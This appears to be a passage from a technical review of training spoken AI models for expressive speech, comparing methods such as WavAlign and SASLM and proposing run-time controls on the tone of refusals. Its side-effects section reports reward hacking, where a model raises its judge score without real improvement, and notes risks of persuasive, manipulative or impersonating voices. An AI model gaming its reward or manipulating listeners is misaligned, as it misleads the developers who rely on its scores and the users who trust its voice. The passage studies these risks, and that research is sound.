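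Reinforcement learning reduced the need for demonstrations. With 20 hours of demonstrations, the full method beat supervised training on all 100 hours. With only five hours, reinforcement learning did not help, because the model still produced too few good replies to train a reliable reward model.

### WavAlign: rewards for the words, demonstrations for the voice

In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards should affect only the text a model writes, because audio judges are too unreliable about sound. They had two models answer the same questions up to eight times, then compared how people and five audio judges ranked the answers. The average rank correlation between a judge and the human ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 for content and from 0.09 to 0.51 for sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they later used to provide rewards, reached only 0.15 for one model's sound and 0.29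 for the other's.

The answers also sounded much alike. The variance of the human ratings was about 1 for content but only 0.39 and 0.51 for sound. A training method that picks the best of several attempts therefore has to choose between similar-sounding ones, and it also chooses badly. In addition, a single score applies to hundreds of speech tokens, most of which did not affect it.

WavAlign combines the two kinds of training in one step:

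loss = (1 − *λ*) × error on the demonstrations + *λ* × reward loss on text tokens only

The weight *λ* rises to as much as 0.8 when at least one of the model's four attempts is acceptable and their scores differ clearly. Otherwise, the model learns mostly by imitating the demonstrations, which train both the words and the voice.

Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of training on VStyle, which covers style instructions, role play and empathy. The scores are out of 5.

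| Training | VITA-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Demonstrations only | 2.59 | 2.71 |
| Fixed pairs of better and worse replies, all tokens | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| Reinforcement learning, all tokens | 2.43 | 2.65 |
| WavAlign | 2.91 | 2.90 |

Training on fixed pairs lowered VITA-Audio's empathy score from 4.01 to 1.05. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided both the rewards and these scores, which could favour WavAlign. But people who compared WavAlign's speech with the original VITA-Audio's found it more natural in 66% of cases and less natural in 20%.

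Yang and colleagues applied rewards to all the tokens of the same Kimi-Audio model and reported a large improvement. This seems to conflict with WavAlign, but their model first learned from expressive demonstrations, which gave it more varied replies to choose from, and much of its gain may be in the words. Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning on all tokens didn't ruin Kimi-Audio either, and only training on fixed pairs damaged it severely.

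Even training on fixed preferences doesn't always damage the voice. SASLM's ratings rose slightly after it was trained on preferences about speech. That training compared different readings of the same text, so a good answer in a poor voice couldn't count as a good example of speech. Chen and colleagues weighted content and sound equally in their pairs, so a reply with much better content could win despite sounding worse.

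WavAlign's weakness for refusals is that their tone depends largely on the demonstrations, and only 74 of its 13,510 training examples come from datasets labelled as safety-related. VITA-Audio's safety score on a test of harmful requests rose from 94.1 to 97.1, but that test checks only the text. The model seems to refuse more reliably, but how its refusals sound is unknown.

### Side effects of training for expression

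**Reward hacking** occurs when a model improves its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues warn, based on earlier work rather than their own measurements, that it can produce speech that scores well but sounds unnatural. Yang and colleagues' results show a mild sign of it. Human listeners rated the model trained on the judge's scores slightly lower than the judge did (4.303 compared with 4.382), but rated all the other systems in the table higher than the judge did.

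The difference is small, and the listeners heard only a sample. They also rated this model 0.31 points higher than the supervised version, compared with 0.43 in the judge's scores, so most of the improvement seems real.

The evidence for **loss of intelligibility** is clearer. Using the hidden states raised SASLM's word error rate, and the bottleneck removed most of this increase. Self-reward then lowered the rate slightly, probably because garbled versions got no reward. Tu and colleagues also trained a text-to-speech program on UltraVoice. On an outside set of emotional sentences, its word error rate was 5.41%, about twice the 2.73% of EmoVoice, a program developed alongside that test set. Losing the word "can't" from a refusal would do more harm than a slightly wrong tone.

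Training can also weaken a model's other abilities. ParaS2SAlign includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and without it, general conversation scores dropped significantly. When Yang and colleagues continued supervised training for more than ten passes through the data, the model began giving short answers even to users who wanted detail. UltraVoice improved most general scores, but the smallest model's score on harder reasoning questions fell from 24.7 to 20.1.

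**Over-acting** is harder to establish because none of these studies measured it directly, but there are reasons to suspect it in SASLM. Its emotion criterion takes off half a point for too little intensity but lists no deduction for too much. During self-reward training, its pitch variation rose by 9%, while the judge's rating for emotion rose by only 0.03. About three-quarters of its expressive training data comes from a dataset named after the video game *Genshin Impact*, and a game character's delivery could be too theatrical for a medical device.

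But the judge's naturalness rating also rose slightly, from 4.45 to 4.49. The faults Wang and colleagues report from their human evaluation are breathiness, breaks in the voice and unstable energy, not exaggerated emotion.

Wang and colleagues name more persuasive voices, emotional manipulation and impersonation as risks. Tu and colleagues warn of fraud. Neither team measured whether training made people more likely to believe or obey the model. The experiment on audible smiles described earlier suggests that it might, since people trusted a smiling voice more with their money.

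A better tone could therefore make mistakes harder to notice. If the model wrongly refuses a request because the dispenser has miscounted the tablets, a user may object to a brusque refusal but accept a gentle one. A developer could test this by playing people the same wrong refusal in the model's voice from before and after training, and counting how many question each version.

### Controls at run time

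Training changes how often a model gets the tone wrong, but it can't guarantee the right tone in any particular reply. Developers can also add controls that act during the conversation. None of the training studies above tested the controls below as a way to prevent conflicts, so the delays given for them are estimates.

| Control | Closest published test | Likely added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait to speak until the answer is known | None in these studies | The rest of the lookup, often a second or more |
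| Use a neutral tone for every refusal | A style instruction for each reply, in Lin and colleagues' cascade | Almost none |
| Share one emotional state between voice and body | Emotion from a face or sensors as an input to speech, by Dindar and colleagues | Almost none, unless the voice waits for the body |
| Check the speech and generate it again if it fails | Selection among many versions, but only during training | At least the time to generate and check a sentence |

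**Delaying the opening words** prevents a bright "Let me check that for you" from raising false hopes, but in the earlier robot timeline it would add 1.4 seconds of silence. If a reasoning model needs eight seconds, the user may think the device has broken. Saying the phrase in an even tone would add no delay and suit good or bad news, though this still needs testing with listeners.

**A neutral tone for refusals** is easy to add as a rule, because the software that decides whether to refuse can send an instruction to use that tone along with the content. But the resulting speech may not be neutral, since Lin and colleagues' cascade seemed to fail to produce even a neutral tone in some replies.

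A neutral refusal may also seem indifferent to someone in distress. A flat reply to a sad question scores only 2 out of 5 under Yang and colleagues' guideline, so training on their reward would discourage the neutral delivery that this rule requires. A developer who uses both the rule and the reward would need to add refusals to the guideline and decide how they should sound. "Gentle and serious" is probably a better target than "neutral".

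**A shared emotional state** could use the same kind of valence and arousal values as Sympatheia. Sympatheia's values describe the user, but a robot's voice, face and lights would need values that describe the reply. If the robot's face copied the values of a user in pain, it would look pained too. Sending two values to each part takes almost no time, but the voice may still have to wait for a slower face, as in the robot timeline.

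**Generating the speech again** requires a check before the user hears anything. If attempts are independent, the average wait is:

average wait = (time to generate a sentence + time to check it) ÷ share of attempts that pass

If generation takes 1 second, the check takes 0.3 seconds and 80% of attempts pass, the average wait is about 1.6 seconds. Even a sentence that passes the first time takes 1.3 seconds, while a system that streams its speech could start sooner. So it makes sense to check only refusals, warnings and other replies where a wrong tone would do the most harm.

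The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. Chen and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same question sounded much alike, so if a refusal comes out cheerful, the second attempt may too. Each new attempt should therefore use a different style instruction. The system could also generate several versions at once, as SASLM does during training. This would use more computing power but take less time than trying them one by one.

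Audio judges make errors, so the check will reject some suitable replies and pass some unsuitable ones. After two or three failures, the system could play a recorded refusal that listeners have already approved. For a device with only a few possible refusals, recordings might be better from the start, because they need no generation or checking. But a recording would sound the same whether the user is mildly annoyed or close to tears.
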